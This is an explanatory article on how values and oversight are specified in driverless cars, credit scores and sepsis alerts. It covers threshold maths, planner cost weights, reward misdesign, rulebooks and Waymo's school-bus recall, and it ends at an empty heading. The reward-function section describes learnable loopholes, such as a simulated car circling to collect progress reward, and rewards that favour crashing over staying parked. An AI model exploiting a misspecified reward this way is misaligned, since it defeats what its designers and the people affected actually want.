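# Value specification and oversight in driverless cars, credit scoring and clinical decision support

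## Where value judgements enter an automated decision

An automated decision system takes in data about a case, computes a prediction or a plan, and either acts on the result or passes it to a person who acts. Driverless cars, credit scores and clinical decision support (software that gives health workers predictions, alerts or recommendations about a patient) all work this way. As well as data, each system needs someone to decide beforehand what counts as a good outcome, which mistakes are worse than others, and what happens when two rules conflict. Value specification means turning those preferences into quantities and rules that a machine can act on. Oversight means the arrangements people use to check, correct or stop the system, before and after it goes into use.

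### Three decisions

A driverless car comes up behind a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing to let children off. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the general design of the company's robotaxi software. The software combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar readings over time, uses them to predict what other road users will do, and generates possible paths for the car. A model trained on images and text helps with rare scenes, though Waymo (2026) considers such models too slow for real-time control. The car then brakes or proceeds without a person approving the manoeuvre first. The Texas Department of Public Safety, in *DPS Reminds Drivers to Obey Traffic Laws, Watch For Children*, warns that children may step into the road without checking for traffic. They bear the harm if the car wrongly proceeds, while waiting unnecessarily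 costs its passengers and the drivers behind some time.

A lender receives an application for a car loan and looks up the applicant's credit score. The US consumer finance regulator defines such a score, in CFPB's *What is a credit score?*, as a prediction of credit behaviour based on a person's credit reports. The score is usually a number between 300 and 850, and it reflects payment history, unpaid debt, the age of accounts and recent applications for credit. According to VantageScore's *Lender FAQs*, the developers of one widely used score, VantageScore 4.0, searched 45 million anonymized credit files from 2014 to 2016 for the attributes that best predicted which borrowers would default within 24 months. The lender uses the score to accept or refuse the applicant, and to set the interest rate and credit limit. A default costs the lender money and usually hurts the borrower too. A mistaken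 refusal costs the lender only the profit on one loan, but it leaves the applicant without the car.

Some hospitals use software to score patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, supplies one such tool, the Epic Sepsis Model. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) list demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data among the inputs to its first version. The second version was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). When the score passes a set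 level, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. An error in either direction can harm the patient. A missed case delays antibiotics and fluids, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary drugs and tests and takes up staff time that another patient may have needed.

### What somebody has to specify

The **objective** is the quantity that designers build a system to make as large or as small as possible. For the credit score and the sepsis score, it is roughly prediction error, because the developers fitted each model so that its output would closely track a recorded outcome. The objective does not include the lender's profit or the patient's survival, which enter the decision later, when a person or a rule turns the score into an action. A driverless car's software has to choose a path itself, which requires weighing progress along the route against risk. Waymo calls safety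 the "non-negotiable foundation" of its system, a description that gives safety priority without specifying how much progress to give up for a given reduction in risk.

Creditworthiness and sepsis are hard to record directly, so developers train on a **proxy**, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. VantageScore's proxy is default within 24 months. A borrower who keeps up the payments by going without heating counts as a success on that measure. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic developed its sepsis model using a definition that counts a case only once a clinician has ordered both a body-fluid culture and antibiotics, and a bedside score of organ failure has risen by two points or more. Wong and colleagues, who used a similar label, list as a limitation of their study that patients with sepsis who never received treatment do not count as cases. The school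 bus's flashing lights are also a proxy, standing in for the presence of children near the road.

A **constraint** is a condition the system must meet even when it would gain by breaking it. Under the Texas Transportation Code's *Passing a School Bus; Offense*, a driver approaching a bus with its signal on must stop, and may not proceed until the bus moves, its driver waves the car on, or the signal is turned off. (Vehicles on a separate roadway are exempt.) In lending, VantageScore stopped using medical debt in January 2023, after finding that this would barely reduce predictive performance and would benefit borrowers. The exclusion has since applied to everyone, including any applicant whose medical debts would have made the prediction more accurate. Constraints can also harm people. Epic recommends disregarding sepsis scores from the first hour of evaluation when no blood count is available,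 because those scores vary too much, and at the University of Michigan Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30.1% of sepsis cases on that ground.

Rules and goals can also conflict, and a **priority ordering** determines which one takes precedence. A car should stay stopped for a school bus but also keep out of the bus's way, and those two requirements can conflict. A lender that refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, however good their score, has ranked that rule above the prediction. Many hospitals let staff mute sepsis alerts for some hours, and during that time the mute overrides the alarm even if the patient's score rises.

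The last choice is the **threshold**, the predicted probability at which a system acts, for example by refusing a loan or raising an alarm. The lender has a cut-off score. Epic suggested a sepsis score of 25 for hospitals' initial evaluation and leaves the final threshold to each health system. The car's software needs a limit for the estimated chance that a child will step out, and the car will not move if the estimate is above that limit.

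A credit score of 620 and a sepsis score of 25 are positions on a scale, not probabilities, and somebody has to find out what risk each position corresponds to. VantageScore refers lenders to the credit bureaus for charts that do this. **Calibration** makes a predicted probability usable. It means that among cases given a 10% risk, about 10% have the outcome. A model can rank people well without being calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the ranking of patients unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then get advice against advanced surgery.

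A cut-off can't safely be carried over from one scale or place to another. Haughwout, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Methodology Update* that a 720 on one credit score may not be equivalent to a 720 on another with the same range. Wong and colleagues needed a cut-off of 14 in one health system and 37 in another to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

### The threshold rule

Given a calibrated probability, the right threshold follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the event in question, say sepsis or a default, will occur. The choice is between acting and holding back. Let C be the cost of acting wrongly, when the event was not going to occur, and B the cost of wrongly failing to act when it was. Acting turns out to be a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, and its expected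 cost is p × B. Acting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + B) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + B).

With C = 1 and B = 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. Counting the outcomes for 100 patients who each have a 10% risk confirms this. Treating all of them means 90 needless treatments with a harm of 1 each, and treating none means 10 missed cases with a harm of 9 each, so the total is 90 either way. At a risk of 20%, the total is 80 for treating and 180 for not treating, so treating is better. Only the ratio of B to C matters, because the units cancel.

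Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace the first derivation to the medical researchers Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds a third option, testing before treating, and so has two thresholds. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, applied the same reasoning to machine learning, choosing the prediction with the lowest expected cost.

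The rule depends on assumptions that may not hold in practice. It assumes that the choice of action does not affect whether the event occurs, which is doubtful when a lender charges a risky applicant more interest, since higher payments can themselves cause a default. It also assumes that the probabilities are correct. Dominitz and Manski show that when the prediction model has the wrong form, a threshold that would be optimal with correct probabilities may be a poor one, so choosing the model first and the threshold afterwards can lead to poor decisions.

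Even with perfect probabilities, someone has to choose B and C, because no data set of past cases contains them. Surgeons can use ADNEX to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, often with a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues report that when researchers asked clinicians in different countries for a threshold, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A missed malignancy counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary advanced operation at a threshold of 5%, but only 1.5 times as bad at 40%. Some of the spread in thresholds may reflect real differences between patients or health systems, but some of it is probably disagreement about how much one harm matters against another.

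The threshold also depends on whose costs are counted. If refusing a sound applicant costs a lender 1 unit of lost profit and a default costs it 9, the lender should refuse anyone whose risk of default exceeds 10%. If the refusal also costs the applicant 2 units, counting those raises C to 3 and the threshold to 3/12, or 25%, so applicants with a risk between 10% and 25% get the loan. (Counting the borrower's own losses from a default would raise B and lower the threshold.) The formula is equally valid in both cases and does not determine whether the applicant's losses should be included.

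People often set thresholds without any of this in mind, but the threshold still implies a value judgement. Rearranging the formula shows that a threshold t implies a cost ratio B/C of (1 − t)/t. Machine-learning practitioners commonly use 50%, which Dominitz and Manski describe as a convention. It makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad. Another common approach is to pick the threshold that maximizes the sum of two accuracy rates, the shares of cases and non-cases classified correctly. Van Calster and colleagues object that this implicitly treats the event's overall frequency as the best threshold. In their ovarian data that frequency was 49%, which would make a missed cancer barely worse than an unneeded operation.

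Official guidelines can also leave the value judgement unexplained. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US body, recommends some form of preventive treatment for women whose predicted five-year risk of breast cancer exceeds 1.7%. Under the formula, this threshold treats failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer as about 58 times as bad as treating one who will not. Dominitz and Manski looked in the documentation for the reasoning behind the figure and did not find it. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes that a fixed budget of money or time sometimes determines the cut-off instead. If a ward has staff to review twenty patients a day, the threshold is set to select twenty, and whoever decided the staffing level has made the value judgement.

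The rule stops being useful in the school bus case. If a child's death is a million times as bad as a short delay, the car should wait whenever the chance of hitting a child exceeds about one in a million. Estimates of probabilities that small are very hard to check, and a flat requirement to stop and stay stopped avoids relying on them.

### Wrong goals, wrong predictions and failed oversight

When one of these systems causes harm, the fault may lie in its goal. In that case, the system performed as specified, but its objective, proxy, constraints, priority ordering or threshold did not match what people wanted. Alternatively, the goal may have been sound, but the system misperceived or mispredicted the situation. For example, a camera might miss a school bus's stop arm, or a model might give a low risk score to a patient who is plainly deteriorating. In either case, oversight may also have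 failed because the people or procedures meant to catch the error did not.

Engineers make similar distinctions. For *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built small test worlds in which a learning program sees one score, the reward, while a second, hidden score measures how the researchers want it to behave. They call it a specification problem when the two scores differ, and a robustness problem when the scores match but the program still does badly. ISO's international standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) distinguishes insufficient specification from insufficient performance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds a third category, assurance, meaning that human operators can analyse and understand the system. Oversight is broader than assurance, because an operator may understand an error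 but have no power to stop it.

A rough test for whether a harm came from a wrong goal or a wrong prediction is to ask whether it would still have happened if every prediction had been perfect. A sepsis model that predicted its label without error would still miss the patients whom no clinician tested or treated, so the fault lies in using that label as a proxy for sepsis, and better modelling will not fix it. The distinction matters because the two faults need different repairs. A driverless car that fails to detect a bus may need new sensors, while one that follows badly ranked rules needs a better ranking.

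Real cases often involve more than one kind of fault. In the school-bus fault that Waymo reported to the US road-safety regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a new prediction method led cars to detect that they were blocking the bus, and the software then prioritised moving out of its way over staying stopped. Failed oversight usually accompanies another fault, since an error that somebody catches in time does no harm. How much blame the oversight deserves depends on how much time there was to intervene. A loan officer can reread a file before refusing an applicant, but once a car is moving past a school bus, there is almost no time for anyone to step in, so most of the checking has to happen before the software is deployed.

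## How a driverless car weighs safety, law and progress

Many times a second, a driverless car's software predicts what other road users will do, generates possible paths, scores each path and starts along the one with the best score. It repeats these steps as new sensor readings arrive. The predictions can be wrong. The software trades off safety, law and progress mostly when it scores the paths.

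### One planning cycle

The steps are easiest to see in hand-coded planners. Look (2026) built sixteen of them from textbook parts in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*. In each cycle, the planner receives the detected vehicles and their forecast movements over the next six seconds, the drivable area, the car's own speed and acceleration, and a command such as "left" or "straight". One of the methods then samples smooth curves that end at different speeds and at different distances to the side of the intended path, and adds candidates for stopping and for following the car in front. It discards any candidate that would collide with another vehicle's forecast position. It penalizes the rest for discomfort, driving at the wrong speed, straying from the path, passing close to others and leaving the drivable area. It then sends the candidate with the lowest penalty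 to the car's controller as six points, half a second apart.

Traffic law can enter at more than one of these steps. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods, describes a planner that uses the law as a constraint. It looks up the rules for the current scene and removes the manoeuvres they forbid from its list of options, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone. A designer can also leave an illegal manoeuvre on the list and give it a penalty, in which case the car will break the rule whenever the alternatives have higher penalties.

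A simple cost function adds up four harms, each multiplied by a weight:

cost = w₁ × collision risk + w₂ × rule violation + w₃ × discomfort + w₄ × delay.

Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane, on a road with a solid double line down the middle. The car can wait for the van to leave, squeeze past inside its own lane, or cross the line and pass with more room. The table gives invented figures for the three paths, then each path's total cost under three sets of weights.

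| Path | Collision risk (chances in 100,000) | Seconds over the line | Discomfort | Delay (seconds) | Cost with weights 10, 10, 1, 1 | Rule weight cut to 4 | Risk weight cut to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 | **31** | 31 | 31 |
| Squeeze past | 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 47 | 47 | **27** |
| Cross the line | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 45 | **27** | 40 |

With the original weights, the car waits. If the designer cuts the weight on rule violations from 10 to 4, the car crosses the line. If the designer instead halves the weight on collision risk, the car squeezes past the van, the most dangerous of the three paths. The car detects and predicts the same things in all three cases.

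The weights also set trade-offs that perhaps nobody has examined. In the original set, one extra chance in 100,000 of a collision counts as much as ten seconds of delay, so a certain collision counts as much as a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A designer asked to set that figure directly might well choose a different one.

### What crash rate does a reward function accept?

In reinforcement learning, a program practises a task, usually in simulation, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, so it contains the same exchange rates. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2022) reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive, and examines ten of them closely, mostly with help from their authors. It proposes eight sanity checks for reward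 functions. Failing any of the first five means that the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Example in driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Reward for a way of driving, where it should measure results | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from an erratic driver |
| 2. Mismatched preferences | Two trips scored in the opposite order from the one people agree on | A crash halfway scores higher than staying parked |
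| 3. Undesired risk tolerance | A higher acceptable crash rate than people would tolerate | Driving beats parking even with a crash every kilometre |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Unwanted behaviour that raises the score | The car circles, collecting the reward for progress again and again |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about and the function ignores | Without a term for passengers' experience, jerky driving costs nothing |
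| 6. Redundant attributes | The same harm counted twice | Penalties for collisions and for repair bills both cover damage to the car |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Weights adjusted until the program does well in one test | The weights may work badly anywhere else |
| 8. Incomplete description | A paper that omits part of the problem | Readers cannot tell when a trip ends, or how long a time step lasts |

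The third check puts a number on the risk. Knox and colleagues compare a trip that reaches its destination, a trip that goes well until a crash halfway, and a "trip" in which the car never moves. Call the total rewards S for success, K for the crash and N for not moving. If the car succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes, driving and staying put score equally when

N = p × S + (1 − p) × K, which gives p = (N − K) / (S − K).

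In one of the ten papers, a car learned to cross intersections using a reward function that gave 1 point for getting through, took away 10 for a crash, and took away 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. On Knox and colleagues' assumptions, a successful crossing lasts four seconds and scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and sitting still until the 20-second time limit scores −1. Driving and sitting still therefore have the same average score when the probability of a successful crossing is p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which is roughly five successful crossings for each crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, the function favours driving over sitting still for any car that travels more than about 110 metres between crashes.

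That was one of the two best results. The calculation was possible for nine of the ten functions, and in seven of them a crash scored higher than staying parked, so parking would not have scored better at any crash rate. The function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point for each metre of progress and, in Knox and colleagues' reconstruction, deducted 0.00002 points for the total destruction of the car. Under the strictest of the nine, driving scored higher than parking unless the car crashed more than about once per kilometre. The team roughly estimated that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

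These weights come from research projects in simulation, and one of the seven functions came from a racing video game, so they don't show that cars on public roads use such weights. One practical argument for a lenient crash penalty is that a beginner program that loses heavily for every crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a program that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. In practice, all eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the terms by trial and error until the program drove acceptably.

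*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found similar weaknesses two years later. Many functions applied one fixed penalty to every collision, so bumping something at walking pace was penalized as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Several left out comfort. The review also repeats a warning from Knox's team that if an obstacle blocks the road and each second of waiting adds a small penalty, a long enough wait is penalized more than driving into the obstacle.

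Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. The US Department of Transportation already valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. Somebody would still have to price a frightened passenger or a blocked junction, but others could then see the price and dispute it.

### A following distance that cannot be traded away

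Another approach takes collision avoidance out of the sum. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of conditions that the car must meet however much time it would save by breaking them. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driving technology. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it, so no car can guarantee its own safety. The conditions are instead meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash. They express five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way when others fail to give it, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

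For the first of those rules they calculate a minimum gap. The worst case they allow for is that the car in front brakes hard while the car behind takes a moment to respond, and is still speeding up during that moment. Let v be the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. Let t be the rear car's response time, a its greatest acceleration during that time, b the braking it will then apply at the least, and f the hardest braking expected from the front car. The safe gap is

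d = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2b) − u² / (2f),

or zero if that comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, so it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before braking. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 metres. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 metres to stop, and the safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 36.75 metres, and the safe gap falls to 22 metres.

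One assumption about braking therefore cuts the gap from two seconds of travel to 1.1. The shorter gap lets more cars use the road but makes stops harsher. It also depends on the brakes and road surface performing as the formula assumes. A car that keeps 22 metres and then manages only 4 m/s² on a wet road will, in the worst case, hit the stopped car in front at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. The people in both cars bear that risk, while everyone on the road benefits from smoother traffic.

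Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They argue that regulators should set the values, perhaps with different ones for human drivers and for ice or rain. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says the model draws a line between assertive and aggressive driving, and calls that line social because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

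When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b once its response time is over, and must keep braking until the gap is safe again. Under the assumptions, a car that does this will not hit the one in front unless that car reverses or brakes harder than f. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this result for cars driving one behind another, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. The proof covers only the planning, so a car that misjudges the distance to the vehicle ahead can still hit it. Many paths may also meet the safety conditions, so a planner still needs a cost function or a ranking to choose among them.

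### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues described a ranking system they used on the cars of nuTonomy, a company then developing robotaxis. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly a course of events breaks the rule. For example, a speed-limit rule can count the seconds the car spends above the limit, and a rule against hitting people can measure the energy transferred to their bodies. Measuring by degree keeps a rule useful even when the car cannot avoid breaking it, so if a collision is unavoidable, the car will still try to slow down first.

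The rulebook then ranks the rules by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it breaks some rule more badly, it does better on a higher-ranked rule. In the van example, if the rule against collisions ranks above the rule on double lines, the car would cross the line to avoid a crash, however long it stayed there. No amount of benefit on lower-ranked rules can justify a worse violation of a higher-ranked one, whereas in a weighted sum enough delay can outweigh any violation.

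In a rulebook, one rule can rank above another, the two can rank equally, or they can have no order between them. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of two rules that might be left unordered. An ordinary weighted sum is the special case in which all the rules have equal rank.

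Censi and colleagues work through a scene much like the one with the van. Their rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest and keeping the path short lowest. Between these are two rules, staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle, which are not ranked against each other. This makes stopping behind the obstacle the worst choice, but whoever completes the ranking must decide whether the car squeezes past or crosses the lane boundary. The team tested both rankings on the planner of its research car. The car crossed the boundary when clearance ranked above lane-keeping, and stayed in its lane and passed close to the obstacle when the order was reversed. They regard the incomplete ranking as a strength, because a regulator can fix the few priorities that matter to the public and leave the rest to manufacturers.

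Some of those priorities are uncomfortable. In another experiment, two vehicles suddenly appear ahead, one driving the wrong way in the car's lane and the other in the opposite lane, and the car can't stop in time. If the rulebook ranks all collisions equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more distance to brake and so makes the impact slower. If avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane, which reduces the company's liability but makes the impact faster.

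A strict ranking can also go wrong when outcomes are uncertain. A moving car always has some small chance of hitting someone, so a top-ranked rule to minimize that chance would keep it parked. Designers can avoid this by ignoring violations below a cut-off, such as a minimum clearance, but choosing the cut-off means trading safety against progress, which the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) is one of two recent attempts to extend the method to uncertain outcomes.

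There is also no agreed ranking of rules to give the car. NuTonomy's software used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rules as minor as not scaring farm animals. They put human safety first but considered the order of nearly every other group of rules open to discussion. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, reorders its groups of rules for different driving situations and offers its orderings only as reference baselines. The school-bus fault described earlier shows how much can depend on two neighbouring rules in a ranking.

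### When nobody writes the weights

Even a hand-written planner may have weights that no person chose. Look set the weights by random search, keeping the values that came closest to human driving with the fewest collisions on 120 recorded scenes. Planners that learn from data may have no separate terms for safety, law or delay.

The simplest kind of driving system learns by imitation. It is trained to reduce the distance between the path it proposes and the path a human driver took in the same situation. What counts as good driving then depends on which drivers the developers choose and how they measure distance. If the drivers habitually exceed the speed limit, so will the car. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that two paths can be equally far from the human one even if only one involves needless hard braking. Small errors also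 add up until the car is somewhere no human driver in the data was, with few examples of how to recover. Developers therefore add a second stage of training, in which the car learns from rewards, a stronger model or comparisons between paths.

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, trains the scoring step on human driving and judgments. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024), the company's own account, describes a system that proposes many possible behaviours, ranks them and picks the best, many times a second. It ranks them using a learned reward, fitted so that what expert drivers did in each recorded scene is the most probable choice. Where experts have too little experience to copy, staff label simulated scenes, for instance by marking one choice as better than another. The system still makes trade-offs, but they are encoded in a network's parameters, so an engineer can't read off how much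 weight it gives a second of delay.

Human ratings make some of the weights visible again. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 4,021 rare and difficult driving scenes that Waymo researchers published. For scenes in the validation and test sets, trained raters compared three possible five-second paths, using a single page of instructions that serves as a cost function. Each path started with 10 points. The raters took off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, and they could deduct more when several faults occurred together. On this scale, an unsafe path loses as much as an illegal one, or as much as a safe, legal path that is inefficient and brakes unnecessarily.

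A model's path gets the score of the closest rated path, reduced if the two are too far apart. The final score never drops below 4, so it can't distinguish a poor path from a disastrous one. This matters more when developers train models on the score. Poutine, which was trained with the score as a reward, reached 7.99, while AutoVLA, whose reward was based on distance from the recorded path, reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the reward. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two models also learned from different data, and a third model with no reinforcement learning scored 7.74.

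Some developers use another AI model to compare paths. *VL-DPO* (2026) used a model trained on images and text to produce pairs of paths, one preferred and one rejected, and trained a planner to make the preferred path more likely. The planner scored 11.94% higher than the starting model on Waymo's rater scale. The paper contrasts the conservative driving of the earlier versions with the more efficient paths of the new one, so the model's judgements had shifted the balance from caution towards progress.

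Waymo's robotaxis learn partly in simulation, from rewards and penalties. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate system, called the Critic, that grades the driving for safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness and comfort. The post doesn't give the relative weights of these criteria. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but it now has far more data from driverless trips, and the Critic identifies moments in those trips where the car needed a better alternative. As human driving becomes a smaller part of the training, the way the company tunes the Critic matters more.

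### The checks that remain

None of these companies lets its learned software drive alone. At Waymo, a separate onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that violate them. Torc, another trucking company, constrains its learned software with rule-based guardrails. Aurora treats the clear rules of the traffic code as conditions its driving must always meet, and uses learning for questions it says the code can't settle, such as how quickly to slow down when another driver cuts in.

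The case for such checks is that learned models sometimes fail in ways nobody expects. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that even the best models hallucinate and that a car can't reload after a mistake. He was also criticizing competitors' designs, but some independent evidence supports him. Look took UniAD, a 2023 driving model that goes from camera images to a planned path, and replaced only its planner. In a simulator built from recordings of real drives, nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher than the learned one, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. The original planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best replacement finished the route with the same perception, so the perception had been good enough. A newer learned model scored 44.9, so this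 isn't evidence that hand-written planning is better in general. Most of the textbook planners also favored safety over progress, driving more slowly and getting less far.

How much of the checking should be hand-written is still disputed. Waymo's validation layer is partly AI, while *DriveReferee* (2026) argues that the final geometric check of whether a path would hit something need not be learned. A fixed rule is easier to inspect, but it will sometimes be wrong. Bagnell writes that Aurora's engineers built in a condition that the car never leaves the roadway. Xu and colleagues object to scoring systems that heavily penalize leaving the road, since in rare emergencies a car might reasonably put two wheels on the verge. Which approach is safer depends on how often each kind of emergency occurs and how reliably the software can tell them apart.

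### Trolley dilemmas and ordinary risk

Public debate about the values of driverless cars has often centred instead on the philosophers' trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. The Moral Machine, a website that MIT researchers launched in 2016, turned this into a survey about cars with failed brakes. It collected about 40 million choices from people around the world, who generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

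The survey has obvious limits as a guide to engineering. Its scenarios offer two certain outcomes and known victims, while a car has uncertain forecasts, many possible paths and, nearly always, working brakes. Censi and colleagues consider trolley problems a real matter for driverless cars, which may have to solve them in a split second. But the crash in their own example was unavoidable only because they made the other vehicles appear suddenly 12 metres ahead and capped the car's braking at 3.5 m/s². At 8 m/s², the figure used above for the car in front, it could have stopped from the same speed in under six metres. Some designs also rule out the tram driver's choice in advance. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires the car to avoid a crash only if it can do so without causing another, and Bagnell describes the same restriction in Aurora's trucks. This restriction answers the trolley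 problem by forbidding the vehicle to divert the harm, even when fewer people would suffer.

The better argument for the dilemmas' relevance concerns small risks repeated many times. Suppose that passing 20 centimetres closer to cyclists lowers the passengers' chance of a crash by two in a billion and raises the cyclist's by one in a billion. No single ride contains a dilemma, but over ten billion such passes, the closer line prevents 20 crashes for passengers and causes 10 for cyclists, who have no car body to protect them and never agreed to the ride. A clearance setting or a rater's deduction determines which line the car takes. The Moral Machine's answers give little help in deciding how much extra risk a cyclist should bear, because they concern who should die in an unavoidable crash.

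## Driving failures caused by wrongly ordered priorities

In September 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis began to slow or stop for school buses and then drive past them while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo explained the cause in a recall report filed on December 10 with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The software already had a feature to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, which had not caused this problem before. A software release of August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on to clear the way.

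### Keeping clear of the bus, or stopping for it

Keeping out of a bus's way therefore took priority over staying stopped for it, although the law puts stopping first. According to CBS News, all 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm extended.

Perfect predictions would often have prevented this failure. A bus letting children off isn't trying to go anywhere, so an accurate forecast would have shown that the waiting car was blocking nobody. But if the car had been holding up an ambulance behind it, its prediction that it was blocking someone would have been correct, and it would still have driven past the children. Both the prediction and the ordering of priorities were at fault, but the ordering was more serious because it made the children's protection depend on a forecast about traffic flow.

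Waymo changed the order of these priorities in a software update. The company wrote that the updated software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" when it should be waiting for a school bus whose signals are on. The car should therefore keep waiting for the bus even if the software wrongly determines that the car is in the way. Waymo did not describe the update's other changes to behaviour around school buses.

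The first event Waymo later tied to the fault was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On October 30, an internal safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release, and all 3,067 affected cars received it between November 5 and 17. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault. The citations were dated between September 25 and November 14.

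The engineers were studying a rise in the number of times cars passed stopped buses, so this had probably happened before September too. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025, three months before the faulty release. The wrong ordering may have worsened an existing problem.

NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17 because of media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The Waymo car had come out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. It crossed in front of the bus, past the control arm that swings out to keep children where the driver can see them, and close to students who were getting off. It then turned left around the bus and passed the stop arm on the other side. This case also looks different from one in which a car stops and then drives on too soon.

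In December, NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). In the first question, it asked for the criteria by which either the software or remote assistance (staff who answer a car's questions from a distance) may decide that a car can proceed despite a stopped school bus, and whether Waymo believed its approach complied with every applicable law. Investigators were therefore asking for the priority ordering as well as a list of incidents. They also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate how often the cars handle these encounters wrongly.

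### After the fix

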